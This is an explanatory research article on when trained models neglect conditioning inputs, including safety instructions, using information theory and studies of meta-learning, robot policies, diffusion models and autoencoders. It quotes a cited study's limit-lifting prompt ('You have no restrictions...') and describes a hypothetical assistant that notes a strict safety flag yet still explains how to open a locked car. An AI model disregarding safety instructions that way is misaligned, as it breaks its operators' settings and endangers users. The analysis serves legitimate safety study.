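# Do large models learn to ignore conditioning inputs such as safety instructions?

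## What a conditioning input is and what ignoring it means

A conditioning input is an extra input to a machine-learning model that is meant to change the model's output for a given main input. The main input, written x, might be a question, a camera image or a half-finished document. The conditioning input, written c, gives information about how to respond, such as in which language, for which reader or how cautiously. Developers train many models with conditioning inputs, and some of these models do well in training while neglecting c. Neglect is a failure in which the model's output hardly depends on c, even though the correct output does.

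Safety instructions are conditioning inputs too. A language model receives an instruction to refuse dangerous requests in the same way as an instruction to write in bullet points. If training can produce a model that ignores a style tag, it might also produce one that ignores a safety instruction.

Suppose an assistant receives a request x and a flag c, which is either "strict" or "permissive", and must produce an answer y. If a user asks how to open a locked car without the key, the assistant should explain how under the permissive flag, but decline and suggest a locksmith under the strict one. If a user asks for a bread recipe, the flag should make no difference. In a real product, c would be a sentence or more. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how such preambles change a model's internal computation, used "You must always refuse requests related to violence, hacking, or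 illegal activities" as one of its safety prompts and "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely" as a permissive one.

### Where conditioning inputs occur

The most familiar conditioning input is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer or operator places before a conversation. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, merged four public collections into a corpus of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Outsiders had extracted or reconstructed most of them, so the numbers are rough. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Across the corpus, a simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and protocols and about 5% to safety policy. A one-word flag is therefore much simpler than a real safety instruction, which may be a few lines in a long document mostly about other things.

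Other kinds of model have their own versions. A quality tag marks a training text as good or bad, so that the developer can later ask for the good sort. A retrieved document is a passage that a search step fetches and puts in front of the model, which should then answer from the passage and not from its parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights. A robot's control model may take the camera image as x and a typed or spoken command as c. Some models for games and control tasks receive a target score, a number for how well they should do, and choose their actions to match. And c can describe the evaluator: Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, added a label to each training prompt that described who or what would judge the answer, then described a better judge at deployment than any the model had met in training. (Some generative models also carry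 a latent code, a compressed summary that the model infers from the data, and training can leave that unused as well.)

### How training gives c a use

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing language model further on example prompts and answers, adjusting its weights to make the example answers more probable. The error measure, or loss, usually covers only the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard method, which sets the loss to zero on the system prompt and the user's question. This training therefore doesn't teach the model to predict the flag itself. The model learns to use the flag only if reading it makes the answer easier to predict.

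In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The flag matters only to the extent that the score depends on it. If the scorer gives full marks to a detailed car-opening guide under both flags, a model that declines when the flag is "strict" loses points.

### Information in bits

How much c could help is a quantity one can define exactly. Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of heads is nearly always right, and a coin with two heads has none. Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* of 1948 gave the formula, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes with their probabilities p. It also defined conditional entropy, H(y | x), the uncertainty about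 y that remains on average once x is known. Conditional mutual information is then a subtraction:

I(y; c | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, c)

In words, it is the average number of bits that c adds about the output y for someone who already knows x.

For the assistant, we consider only whether the right answer to a sensitive request, such as the one about the car, is to help or to decline. How informative the flag is about this depends on how the operators set it.

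| How operators set the flag on sensitive requests | Uncertainty from x alone | Uncertainty after reading c | Bits that c adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By tossing a fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Strict" nine times in ten | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Always "strict" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Requests for bread recipes add nothing to the averages in any of the three cases. If only one request in ten is sensitive, the averages over all requests are a tenth of these figures.

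To illustrate the last row, suppose operators always choose "strict" for sensitive requests and "permissive" for everything else. The flag is then redundant, because it can be guessed from the request x or from what the model already knows, so using it gains little. The flag and the answer still agree perfectly across the data, and a plot of one against the other would wrongly suggest that the flag governs the answer, even though the request alone is enough to predict it. A flag can also be uninformative by itself but informative once x is known. Let x be a statement that is true half the time, and let a coin toss decide whether the flag means "give the correct verdict" or "give the reverse". The flag alone reveals nothing about whether y is "true" or "false", but it provides a full bit once x is known. Conditioning on x, which is written after the bar, accounts for both cases.

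### A definition of neglect

The formal definition adapts one from Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, who were concerned with models that should pick up a new task from a few examples and instead skip the examples. They defined "complete memorization" as the case in which the mutual information between the model's prediction and those examples is zero, given the test input and the weights. Put c in place of the examples, write ŷ for the model's output and θ for its weights, and neglect is the combination of two facts:

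I(ŷ; c | x, θ) ≈ 0, while I(y; c | x) is large.

The left-hand quantity depends on the model, and we can estimate it by sampling the model's outputs, while the right-hand quantity depends only on the task. A low left-hand value does not by itself mean the model is at fault.

Mutual information can also be written as an average divergence between two probability distributions, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) describes. For the assistant, this compares the distribution of answers under one flag with the distribution when the flags are mixed. The mutual information is zero only if "strict" and "permissive" produce the same distribution of answers. This connects the definition to a testable property, reliance, which is how much the model's output changes when c changes and x stays the same. If the model doesn't rely on c for any request, its output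 has zero mutual information with c, and the reverse also holds, at least for the values of c that actually occur.

"Large" should be judged by comparing the two quantities in the definition with each other, rather than with the information in the whole output. A flag with two values can add at most one bit, while the exact wording of a long answer takes hundreds of bits or more to specify, so almost any safety flag looks negligible beside the whole output. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes something similar for diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. The information that the condition shares with the data is often low compared with everything the network stores. If the task makes the flag worth one bit and the model's answers reflect only 0.02 bits of it, the model is neglecting the flag.

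The right-hand quantity should also be measured on data from the situations in which people will use the model, which can differ from the training set. Suppose that training always paired "strict" with requests about cars and locks and "permissive" with requests about medicine doses. A model can ignore the flag and still respond correctly to every training request. Then a school installs the assistant, sets it to "strict" and expects it to decline questions about doses. Ignoring the flag is now a fault, because the model answers those questions as it did in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the general problem among the reasons why the company's models depart from their intended behaviour: a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations that training did not contain.

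### Four look-alikes

Several other things produce an answer that seems to disregard c, and they call for different responses.

In the mildest case, the input is redundant. The assistant gives the same bread recipe under both flags because that recipe is right under both. This doesn't need fixing, although an input that is redundant in one setting may not be in another, as the school found.

A model may also take in the instruction but lack the skill to carry it out. An assistant that knows almost no Basque will fail an instruction to answer in Basque, however closely its computation tracks the instruction. This can be hard to tell apart from neglect by looking at the output alone. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters under a system prompt to answer only in French. Only 31% of long samples stayed in French throughout,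 but the share rose to 94% when the experimenters increased the weight that the model's attention mechanism gave to the system prompt. The model was therefore already able to write in French, and the original failures came from the prompt having too little influence.

An input may also have no effect because a higher-ranked instruction overrides it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority, from highest to lowest: fixed root rules, system-level rules from OpenAI, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. A user who types "be permissive" into an assistant that its developer has set to "strict" should see no effect. A permissive flag from the developer should not unlock help with a bomb either, since a root rule forbids it. The document allows a model to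 disregard an instruction only if the instruction does not apply or is beyond the model's capabilities. An instruction does not apply if it conflicts with a higher one, a later one has replaced it, or it looks like a mistake. If an instruction is beyond the model's capabilities, the model should say so. A fair way to check whether c was outranked is to remove the competing instruction and see whether c takes effect again.

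The most troubling behavior that resembles ignoring c is registering it and acting against it. Mutual information doesn't measure whether a model follows c or opposes it, so an assistant that helped under "strict" and declined under "permissive" would score a full bit. Its behavior would depend completely on the flag, yet it would get every sensitive request wrong. A harder case is a model that mentions the strict flag in its written reasoning but still explains how to open the car in its final answer, as it would have under "permissive". The definition counts this as neglect if ŷ is only the final answer, but not if ŷ includes the reasoning. The difference between failing to register c and registering but disobeying it matters in practice, because making c more prominent does little for a model that already registers it. The remedy for that model is to change whatever rewards it for breaking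 the instruction.

Asking the model what its instructions were does not reliably settle such cases, because a model can obey a rule that it cannot report. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to keep five banned ingredients out of recipes, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning. Compliance rose from 4% to about 90% with both methods, but the model's score for stating the rule fell from 0.48 out of 5 to 0.16 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.07 after reinforcement learning. The parallel is loose because this rule was in the weights and not in a prompt, but a model's statements about c are still weak evidence of whether c affects its behaviour.

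### Two opposed expectations

People who think about this problem tend to start from one of two intuitions about capable models, and the two point in opposite directions.

One explanation is that a powerful model can do without the extra input and so drops it. Yin and colleagues write that in their setting "a powerful model can simply learn to ignore" the examples, because it has room to store the solution to every training task. The corresponding worry is that the assistant becomes so good at judging requests that the flag adds no information. Language models show signs of the problem too. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, a forum post on the evaluator-label project, reports that the reinforcement-learning experiment needed a sizeable bonus for varied outputs to keep training from settling on solutions that ignored the label.

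The other expectation is that a powerful model uses every input that improves its predictions. It rests on the result in Shannon's paper that learning one quantity never increases the average uncertainty about another. The best possible predictor with access to c is therefore at least as good as the best one without it, and its average loss is lower by I(y; c | x) bits per example. More capable models come closer to the best possible predictor, so they should be the least likely to ignore a useful flag. The French experiment fits this, since the model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times the size of the other, complied in 84% of samples without any help. But two sizes from one model family are weak evidence. The theorem also describes only the best possible predictor, and training may not find it when the gain is a fraction of a bit.

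*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes models that tie what they learn to any fixed pattern in their training prompts. A fixed pattern gives no information about the answer, so a model can come to rely on an input that it was never rewarded for using in training.

The two expectations conflict less than they seem to. Both can accept that a model ignores c when c adds nothing to what the model already has. They differ over whether c adds less as models become more capable. Extra knowledge can make a flag redundant if the flag follows from the request, as it does when operators mark every sensitive question "strict". But if operators set the flag by tossing a coin, no amount of knowledge will let the model predict it. Much therefore depends on how well a model can predict safety instructions from the requests in its training data.

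## Working out whether the training data reward using the input

A developer can estimate before training how much a conditioning input could reduce a model's loss, because the possible reduction depends only on the data. The loss here is log loss, the usual error measure in supervised fine-tuning. A model that gives the correct output a probability q has a loss of −log₂ q bits on that example. The loss is zero when q is 1, one bit when q is 0.5, and 6.6 bits when q is 0.01.

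### The most that reading c can save

Consider a model that sees only x. Write p for the true probabilities of the outputs given x, and q for the probabilities that the model assigns. The model's average loss has two parts:

average loss = H(y | x) + D(p ‖ q)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two distributions, averaged here over x. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p. The best model without c therefore assigns the true probabilities and has a loss of H(y | x) bits per example. By the same argument, the best model that also sees c has a loss of H(y | x, c), which is lower by I(y; c | x) bits per example.

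Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) also proved something close to the converse in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*. They showed that if the output has at least three possible values, then, up to a scaling factor, conditional mutual information is the only measure of the benefit of side information that processing the data can never increase.

Conditional mutual information is symmetric in y and c, so we can also write it in terms of the uncertainty about c:

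I(y; c | x) = H(c | x) − H(c | x, y) ≤ H(c | x)

The inequality holds because the entropy of a flag can't be negative. It means that c can't save more bits than the uncertainty about c that remains after reading x. If a model can guess a signal from x, with or without its parametric knowledge, then reading the signal saves almost no bits, however strongly the right answer depends on it.

The bound is useful because H(c | x) is fairly easy to estimate. A developer can train a small classifier to guess the flag from the request, then measure its log loss on requests held back from training. The developer doesn't need to know any of the right answers. An imperfect classifier has a higher loss than the true H(c | x), so its loss is still an upper bound on the gain from using the flag, apart from sampling error. If the loss is low, the flag can improve the model's predictions only slightly. A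 high loss is less informative, because a flag can be hard to predict and still be irrelevant to the answer. Training one model with the flag and another without it, then comparing their losses, gives a more direct estimate of the gain, but it takes more compute and doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

### The assistant's flag in bits

Suppose that the flag matters for only 2% of the requests to the assistant, borderline ones like the request about the locked car.

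| How the flag behaves on borderline requests | Gain per borderline request, in bits | Gain per response over all requests, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fair coin sets it | 1 | 0.02 |
| The request predicts it with 99% accuracy | at most 0.081 | at most 0.0016 |
| It never varies | 0 | 0 |

The 0.081 in the middle row is the entropy of a coin that lands the same way 99 times in 100. Multiplying it by 2% gives 0.0016.

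The 99% has to be the accuracy on borderline requests, not on all requests. Borderline requests are 2% of the total, so a classifier that always guesses the flag correctly on ordinary requests but is right only half the time on borderline ones is wrong on 1% of all requests. Its overall accuracy is also 99%, but the flag then provides the full 0.02 bits, more than twelve times the figure in the middle row. A developer who checks only the overall accuracy could conclude that the flag is redundant, even though the classifier predicts it no better than chance in the only cases where it matters.

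If the flag never varies, the training data don't show how the model should behave under the other value. A model that ignores the flag has the same training loss as one that would switch behaviour correctly. Training could produce either one, depending on things other than the data, such as what the model learned beforehand.

### Why a small gain does not prove neglect

A small average gain means that training puts only weak pressure on the model to use c. The model may still learn to use c, because the average doesn't show how unevenly the loss falls across the data.

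Of a million training examples, 20,000 are borderline. If a coin flip sets the flag, the best model that ignores it has one extra bit of loss on each of these and none on the rest. A batch of 100 examples contains about two borderline requests, and the model makes a clear error on both that it could avoid by using the flag. This may well be enough for the model to learn to use the flag, even though doing so reduces the average loss by only 0.02 bits per example.

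If the request predicts the flag with 99% accuracy, the best model without the flag is 99% confident in the usual answer. Its loss is about 0.01 bits on each of 19,800 borderline requests and 6.6 bits on each of the 200 exceptions. These exceptions are one in 5,000 training examples, but they account for about four fifths of the loss that the flag could remove. For a simple logistic regression that starts from the best solution without the flag, the total gradient towards using the flag is about 25 times weaker than in the coin-toss case, but it is still not zero and always points the same way.

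However, a large model that sees the same 200 exceptions many times can also remove the loss by memorising their answers. The training loss then falls to zero without the flag, so training no longer rewards using it.

### Models that skip their examples

Yin and colleagues tested this kind of memorisation in meta-learning, which trains models to pick up new tasks from a few examples. Here, c is the set of examples for a task and x is the new item to be judged.

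Yin and colleagues call a set of tasks mutually exclusive if no single function from x to y can solve all of them. In image classification, researchers usually make tasks mutually exclusive by shuffling the labels. A handwritten character might be class 3 in one task and class 17 in the next, so the model has to use the examples to find its label. With 20 shuffled classes, the examples provide up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information per item. If each character keeps the same label in every task, a model can learn the labels once and then ignore the examples.

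Yin and colleagues' simplest test used sine waves. Each task was a wave of a different height, and the model had to predict points on it from a few examples. Two standard methods could do this. Conditional neural processes (CNP) compress the examples into a summary and pass it to a predictor, while MAML adjusts the network's weights with a few training steps on the examples. Yin and colleagues then limited the training heights to 20 values and gave the model a code for the height along with x, which made the examples redundant in training. At test time the heights came from the whole range and the code was random, so only the examples showed the wave's height.

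The CNP ignored its examples and predicted the wave that the code indicated. Its mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for two versions with the regularization described below. MAML did better, with an error of 0.46 compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for its regularized versions, probably because it still takes training steps on the examples at test time. The extra code was the only change to the training inputs, so this is good evidence that redundancy caused the neglect of the examples.

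The effect was larger on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In the "20-way 1-shot" version, the model sees one example of each of 20 characters and must then classify a new drawing. With fixed labels in training, MAML classified only 7.8% of drawings of new characters correctly, compared with 5% for guessing. The regularized version classified 83.3% correctly. MAML did poorly because it had learned to classify the training drawings without using a task's examples. Before any adjustment to those examples, its network already classified 99.2% of training drawings correctly, so the examples could add at most 0.8 percentage points. The regularized network classified only 5% correctly before adjustment, the same as guessing.

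With five examples per character, MAML's average test accuracy was 50.7%, but the standard deviation was 22.9 points. Some runs apparently learned to use the examples and others didn't, even though they trained on the same kind of data. We would expect this if the data only weakly favored one outcome over the other.

### Lower training error and the wrong kind of regularization

A third experiment by Yin and colleagues shows why a developer can't rely on the training loss to reveal the problem. A network had to judge how far an object in a picture had turned from its reference position. The experiment used 50 objects for training and 15 new ones for testing. The network could work out an object's reference position from the examples, or it could memorise all 50 positions and recognise the object from the picture.

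Some of the trained models had memorised the positions and others used the examples, and those that had memorised had lower training error. This is consistent with the derivation, which compares the best possible predictors. A real network that infers the reference position from a handful of pictures will make some errors, while a memorised position can be nearly exact. A developer who picks the model with the lowest training loss would therefore tend to pick one that ignores its examples. Testing on new pictures of the same 50 objects wouldn't help much, because the memorised solution works on those too.

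Weight decay, which pulls all of a network's weights towards zero and is a common remedy for overfitting, helped only a little. The errors on the new objects were as follows.

| Training method | Mean squared error on new objects |
| --- | --- |
| CNP | 8.48 |
| CNP with weight decay | 6.86 |
| CNP with noisy weights throughout | 7.73 |
| CNP with the selective penalty of Yin and colleagues | 2.89 |

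The angles were on a scale from 0 to 10. If they were evenly spread, always answering 5 would give an error of about 8.3, so the plain CNP was no better than a constant guess.

Weight decay applies to the whole network, including the part that reads the examples, so it does not particularly favour using the examples over memorising the answers. The penalty that Yin and colleagues designed applies only to the weights that could store the answers. Training draws each of these weights at random from a bell curve and adjusts the curve's centre and width. The penalty is a constant β times the divergence of this curve from a standard one. Storing 50 reference positions requires precise weights, which incur a large penalty, while the weights that process the examples incur none. The noisy-weights method in the third row of the table applies a similar penalty to every weight and performs far worse,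 which suggests that the benefit comes from the selectivity. In the sine-wave test, the selective penalty drove the weights attached to the code close to zero.

β has to be tuned, because the network still memorises when β is too small and can't store enough to do the task when β is too large. Yin and colleagues also tried limiting the information in the network's internal representation of x instead of in its weights. This sometimes failed on the rotation task, and they suspect the network passed the finished answer through the restricted representation, since a short answer takes few bits. An answer of "help" or "decline" takes only one bit, so a safety flag would be especially exposed to this problem.

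Making the tasks mutually exclusive avoids the need for a penalty, but it isn't always possible. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) points out that one can't shuffle labels when the output is a number on a scale. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a system suggests prescriptions from a patient's symptoms and medical history, and assigning drugs to symptoms at random would make the data useless. A strict or permissive flag is easier to handle, because a developer can write both a helpful answer and a refusal for the same borderline request.

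### Robots that guess the command from the scene

Robot training data have the same weakness. The data for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a command into a robot's movements, usually come from people demonstrating one task many times in one scene. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that each demonstration contains many images but only one command, and that few images look alike across different commands. If a drawer is in view, the command is probably to open or close it. They apply the bound derived above, with the image as x, the command as c and the action as y. If the uncertainty about the command given the image is at most ε, a policy that ignores commands can have a training loss within ε of the best possible.

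In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by training a policy with the commands hidden and comparing it with a normal one. Most of their tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks.

| Test | Success with commands | Success without commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
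| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO Goal is the exception because it pairs the same scene with ten different goals. Picking a goal at random would succeed about 10% of the time, which is close to what the policy without commands achieved. On two large collections of more varied robot data, the policy without commands reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with commands. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the first is 60% higher. In simulated scenes that looked different from the training data, the policy without commands succeeded almost 0% of the time.

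These comparisons show that commands are nearly redundant in much of the data. They don't show that a policy trained with commands ignores them, because the policies in the last column never received any. The bound limits how much a model can gain from the command, but a model can still use an input without gaining from it. Lian and colleagues' claim that low mutual information prevents a model from learning to depend on the command is therefore too strong.

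Direct evidence requires changing the command given to a normally trained policy. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) kept the starting scene fixed and replaced the command with one for another task that was possible in that scene. The policy OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new command in 97% of trials on LIBERO Goal, but in 0 to 1% on LIBERO Object, where the layout reveals the task. On Object it did the scene's usual task instead. A single policy trained on all four LIBERO task groups showed the same difference, so separate training runs don't explain it.

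A second policy, π0.5, behaved differently on LIBERO Object. It carried out the new command in 28% of trials, did the scene's usual task in 30% and completed neither in 42%. The command still influenced its behaviour, but not usefully. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar spread when they gave policies an empty command. On LIBERO Object, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time, X-VLA 60% and π0.5 only 22%. The last figure is uncertain, since Xie and Alanwar measured 62 to 72% for π0.5 with empty or garbled commands. Still, these policies rely on the command to very different degrees, even though it is about equally redundant for all of them.

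Xie and Alanwar also tried to cause neglect by painting a coloured square on every training image from LIBERO Goal, with one colour for each task, so that the image alone revealed the command. The policy still carried out substituted commands in 92% of trials, against 93% for a policy trained without the squares, and it never learned to use the colours. This suggests that redundancy alone isn't enough to cause neglect. Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the pretrained model could already use language, so it fitted the data using the commands before it could learn to use the squares. When two inputs carry the same information, a model tends to rely on the one it can already use. This is mildly encouraging for instructions in plain language, which a pretrained language model can read from the start. However, a request that reveals the instruction is also in plain language, so the model may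 rely on the request instead.

Some policies only partly ignore the command. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that when a command named a different visible object, every policy in the study still mostly picked up the scene's original target. Simple classifiers could recover the requested object from the policies' internal activity, so the information had reached the network but didn't control the action. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), three policies followed the scene, but others moved to where the requested object had been during training, even if another object was now there. The command changed these policies' actions by selecting a remembered location.

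The same memorised movements make some of the worst failures harder to interpret. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which mainly proposes a training method to restore the influence of commands, reports that two well-known policies scored 0% on a modified LIBERO. One modification changed the command, but the other only swapped the positions of objects. A policy can fail after the swap by repeating old movements, even if it reads the command.

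### Noise levels that the image gives away

Ignoring a redundant input can also be harmless. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing random amounts of noise that the developer has added to training pictures. Nearly all such networks receive the noise level as a conditioning input, but they can usually estimate it from the picture itself, just as a person can tell a slightly grainy photograph from a very grainy one.

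In *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) retrained a range of models without noise conditioning. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, so lower is better.

| Model and way of generating | With the noise level | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
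| Flow matching, simple 100-step method | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| EDM | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| uEDM, redesigned to work without the input | 2.04 | 2.23 |
| DDIM, random noise added at each of 1,000 steps | 3.18 | 5.41 |
| DDIM, no added noise, 100 steps | 3.99 | 40.90 |

Most models became somewhat worse, flow matching improved slightly in this test, and only one combination broke down. The others did not break down because large images contain many separate pieces of evidence about the noise. In a simplified case with a single known picture, Sun and colleagues estimate the variance of the inferred noise level as t²/2d, where t is the true level on a scale from 0 to 1 and d is the number of values in the image. The small colour images in their main tests have 3,072 values, so at t = 0.5 the typical error would be about 0.006. *The Geometry of Noise* (2026) proves that uncertainty about the noise level also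 shrinks as the number of values grows when the data are confined to a flat surface of low dimension.

These networks train on squared error, so the gain from the input is measured as the average squared difference between the best prediction with the noise level and the best prediction without it, rather than in bits. On real images, Sun and colleagues found that this was about a thousandth of the size of the prediction. They also gave some networks a noise level that a second network had estimated from the image. Results were similar to those with no noise level, which suggests that removing the input adds only the small error from guessing it.

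The redundancy is harmless here because it also holds when people use the model. A partly finished picture still shows how noisy it is. With a robot, the redundancy can fail, because the user can ask for something that the scene doesn't suggest.

The failure of DDIM shows that a tiny loss at each step can still add up, because generation takes many steps and each starts from the slightly wrong output of the one before. Sun and colleagues derived a limit on the accumulated error from the data and the model's noise settings, without training a network. The limit for DDIM was orders of magnitude higher than for the others. Adding fresh noise at each step largely prevented the failure, probably because it let the errors partly cancel.

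## Judging whether a more powerful model ignores more

Much of the belief that powerful models ignore their extra inputs goes back to variational autoencoders for text, in which the extra input is a code that the model itself produces. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) wanted a language model with an explicit summary of each whole sentence, including properties such as topic and style. They trained two networks together. The encoder reads a sentence y and outputs a distribution q(z | y) over the latent code z, which is a list of numbers. The decoder receives a code drawn from that distribution and must reproduce the sentence word by word. At each step it also receives the previous words of the true sentence. To write a new sentence, one draws a code from a fixed bell-shaped distribution p(z), called the prior, and runs the decoder alone.

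The loss has two terms:

loss = average of −log p(y | z) + D(q(z | y) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which falls when the code helps the decoder predict the words. The second is the divergence of the sentence's code distribution from the prior, which penalizes putting information into the code. If the encoder outputs the prior for every sentence, this penalty is zero, but the codes contain no information about the sentences.

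In nearly all of Bowman and colleagues' first training runs, the KL penalty fell to zero and the decoder became an ordinary language model that ignored the code z. Researchers call this posterior collapse because q(z | y) is known as the posterior. Bowman and colleagues' explanation was that codes are noisy early in training, so the decoder first learns to predict each word from the words before it. Once the decoder ignores the code, almost no gradient reaches the encoder, and the codes never improve.

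They tried two remedies. KL annealing multiplies the penalty by a weight that rises from zero to one, so that the encoder can put information into the code while there is no penalty for doing so. Word dropout replaces some of the previous words with a marker for "unknown", which weakens the decoder and makes the code more useful to it. The table gives their results as negative log-likelihoods on test sentences from a standard collection of English text (lower is better).

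| What the decoder sees | Cost without a code | Total cost with a code | Part of the total that is the charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The previous words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| No previous words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

With a normal decoder, the code reduced the reconstruction loss by one point but added a two-point penalty, so the total loss rose by one point. That increase may not be real, because the total with a code is only an upper bound on the true loss. With a decoder that saw no previous words, the code clearly improved the total. Earlier image models, whose weak decoders predicted every pixel independently, had also used their codes. These results naturally suggested that a strong decoder ignores its code.

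### The cost of using a code

Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that the problem would remain even if training worked perfectly. Their argument treats the model as a way of sending sentences in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a code z, then whatever the code leaves open about the sentence. This looks wasteful, because many different codes would do for one sentence. But the sender can let a second message determine which of them to send. The receiver, after decoding the sentence, runs the same encoder and recovers the second message. The sender therefore gets some of the bits back, and the scheme is known as bits-back coding. The net cost equals the two-term loss, and it has a lower limit:

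average cost ≥ H(y) + average of D(q(z | y) ‖ p(z | y))

Here p(z | y) is the exact distribution of codes for the sentence, as implied by the prior and the decoder. The encoder only approximates this distribution.

Any method of sending sentences y needs at least H(y) bits on average. A decoder that predicts each word as well as possible from the earlier ones reaches this minimum without a code z. Sending a code takes I(y; z) bits and, if the encoder is exact, saves the same number on the sentence itself. Real encoders are slightly wrong, so using the code increases the total number of bits. The best solution for a strong enough decoder is therefore to ignore z.

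Chen and colleagues made use of this by restricting an image decoder to a small window of neighbouring pixels. The window is enough for texture but not for the shape of an object, so the code had to carry the shape.

### A dispute about the cause

Collapse does not require a strong decoder. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) analysed about the weakest decoder possible, which multiplies the code by a matrix and adds random noise of variance σ². This model corresponds to probabilistic principal component analysis, whose exact likelihood is easy to calculate, so it can be studied without the KL penalty. If σ² is fixed at too high a value, the exact likelihood has local maxima at which parts of the matrix are zero and the matching parts of the code have no effect. In effect, the model treats real variation in the data as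 noise. Lucas and colleagues proved that, for the linear model, the two-term loss adds no further local maxima of this kind. Training can escape the existing ones if it also adjusts σ². They also found that annealing the KL penalty helped only temporarily, because the codes usually collapsed again once the penalty returned to full strength.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, used a similar stability analysis to derive a threshold for collapse, which sets in when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the data's largest variance in any direction. Their experiments with several architectures matched this prediction.

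Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) proved in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* that the exact posterior collapses if and only if the fitted model gives the data the same likelihood for every value of the code. Their example has 5,000 data points in two well-separated clusters and a flexible model whose code is a label with two values. In one best fit, each label stands for one cluster. In another, both labels stand for the whole data set, and the decoder reproduces the two clusters without using the label. Both fits have the same likelihood, so the objective does not favor the one that uses the label. The theorem nearly restates the definition of collapse, and its proof takes a few lines of Bayes' rule. It does not predict which of the equally good fits training will find. The example is more informative because it involves no approximation error, so approximation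 error cannot be the cause of the collapse.

These explanations are more compatible than the titles suggest. Using the code and ignoring it often score equally or almost equally well on the training objective, so other factors, such as encoder error, the noise setting or the starting point, determine which the model learns. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes such a case, in which the decoders are pretrained language models and the code is supposed to select a way of reasoning. A decoder can already attain the optimum by ignoring the code and reproducing the base model's answers. That solution is also close to the starting point, since training begins from the base model.

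The problem affects models of human preferences. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examined VPL, a method that infers a code for each user and conditions its judgments of answers on that code. The codes carried some information at first, then drifted to the prior. After that, replacing a user's code with random noise barely changed the model's judgments.

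### Image generators that ignored their noise

Image generators can ignore an input even when training adds no penalty for using it. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) describes pix2pix, a system that turns one image into another, such as a line drawing into a photograph. Many photographs could match one drawing, so its designers first gave the generator random noise as a second input, hoping for varied results. The generator ignored the noise. They then replaced it with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, but the results still varied only slightly.

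*Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* (2017), which introduced the follow-up system BicycleGAN, attributes this to the training objective. One part of the loss measures the distance between the generated image and the one true photograph. The noise is drawn independently of that photograph, so varying the output with the noise can't reduce the expected distance. The other part comes from a second network that scores how real each image looks on its own, so a generator can satisfy it by producing the same convincing photograph every time. Because neither part rewards variety, BicycleGAN rewards it indirectly by requiring that a network be able to recover the noise from the finished image.

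### How much of this applies to an instruction

A system prompt c, unlike a latent code z, comes from outside the model. An encoder computes z from the sentence that the decoder must produce, so the loss for that sentence has to count the information in z. An operator writes c independently, and the loss in supervised fine-tuning covers only the answer.

| Extra input | Cost of the information in it | Saving on the output | Best possible net gain |
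| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent code z | I(y; z) | I(y; z) | 0 |
| Given instruction c | 0 | I(y; c \| x) | I(y; c \| x) |

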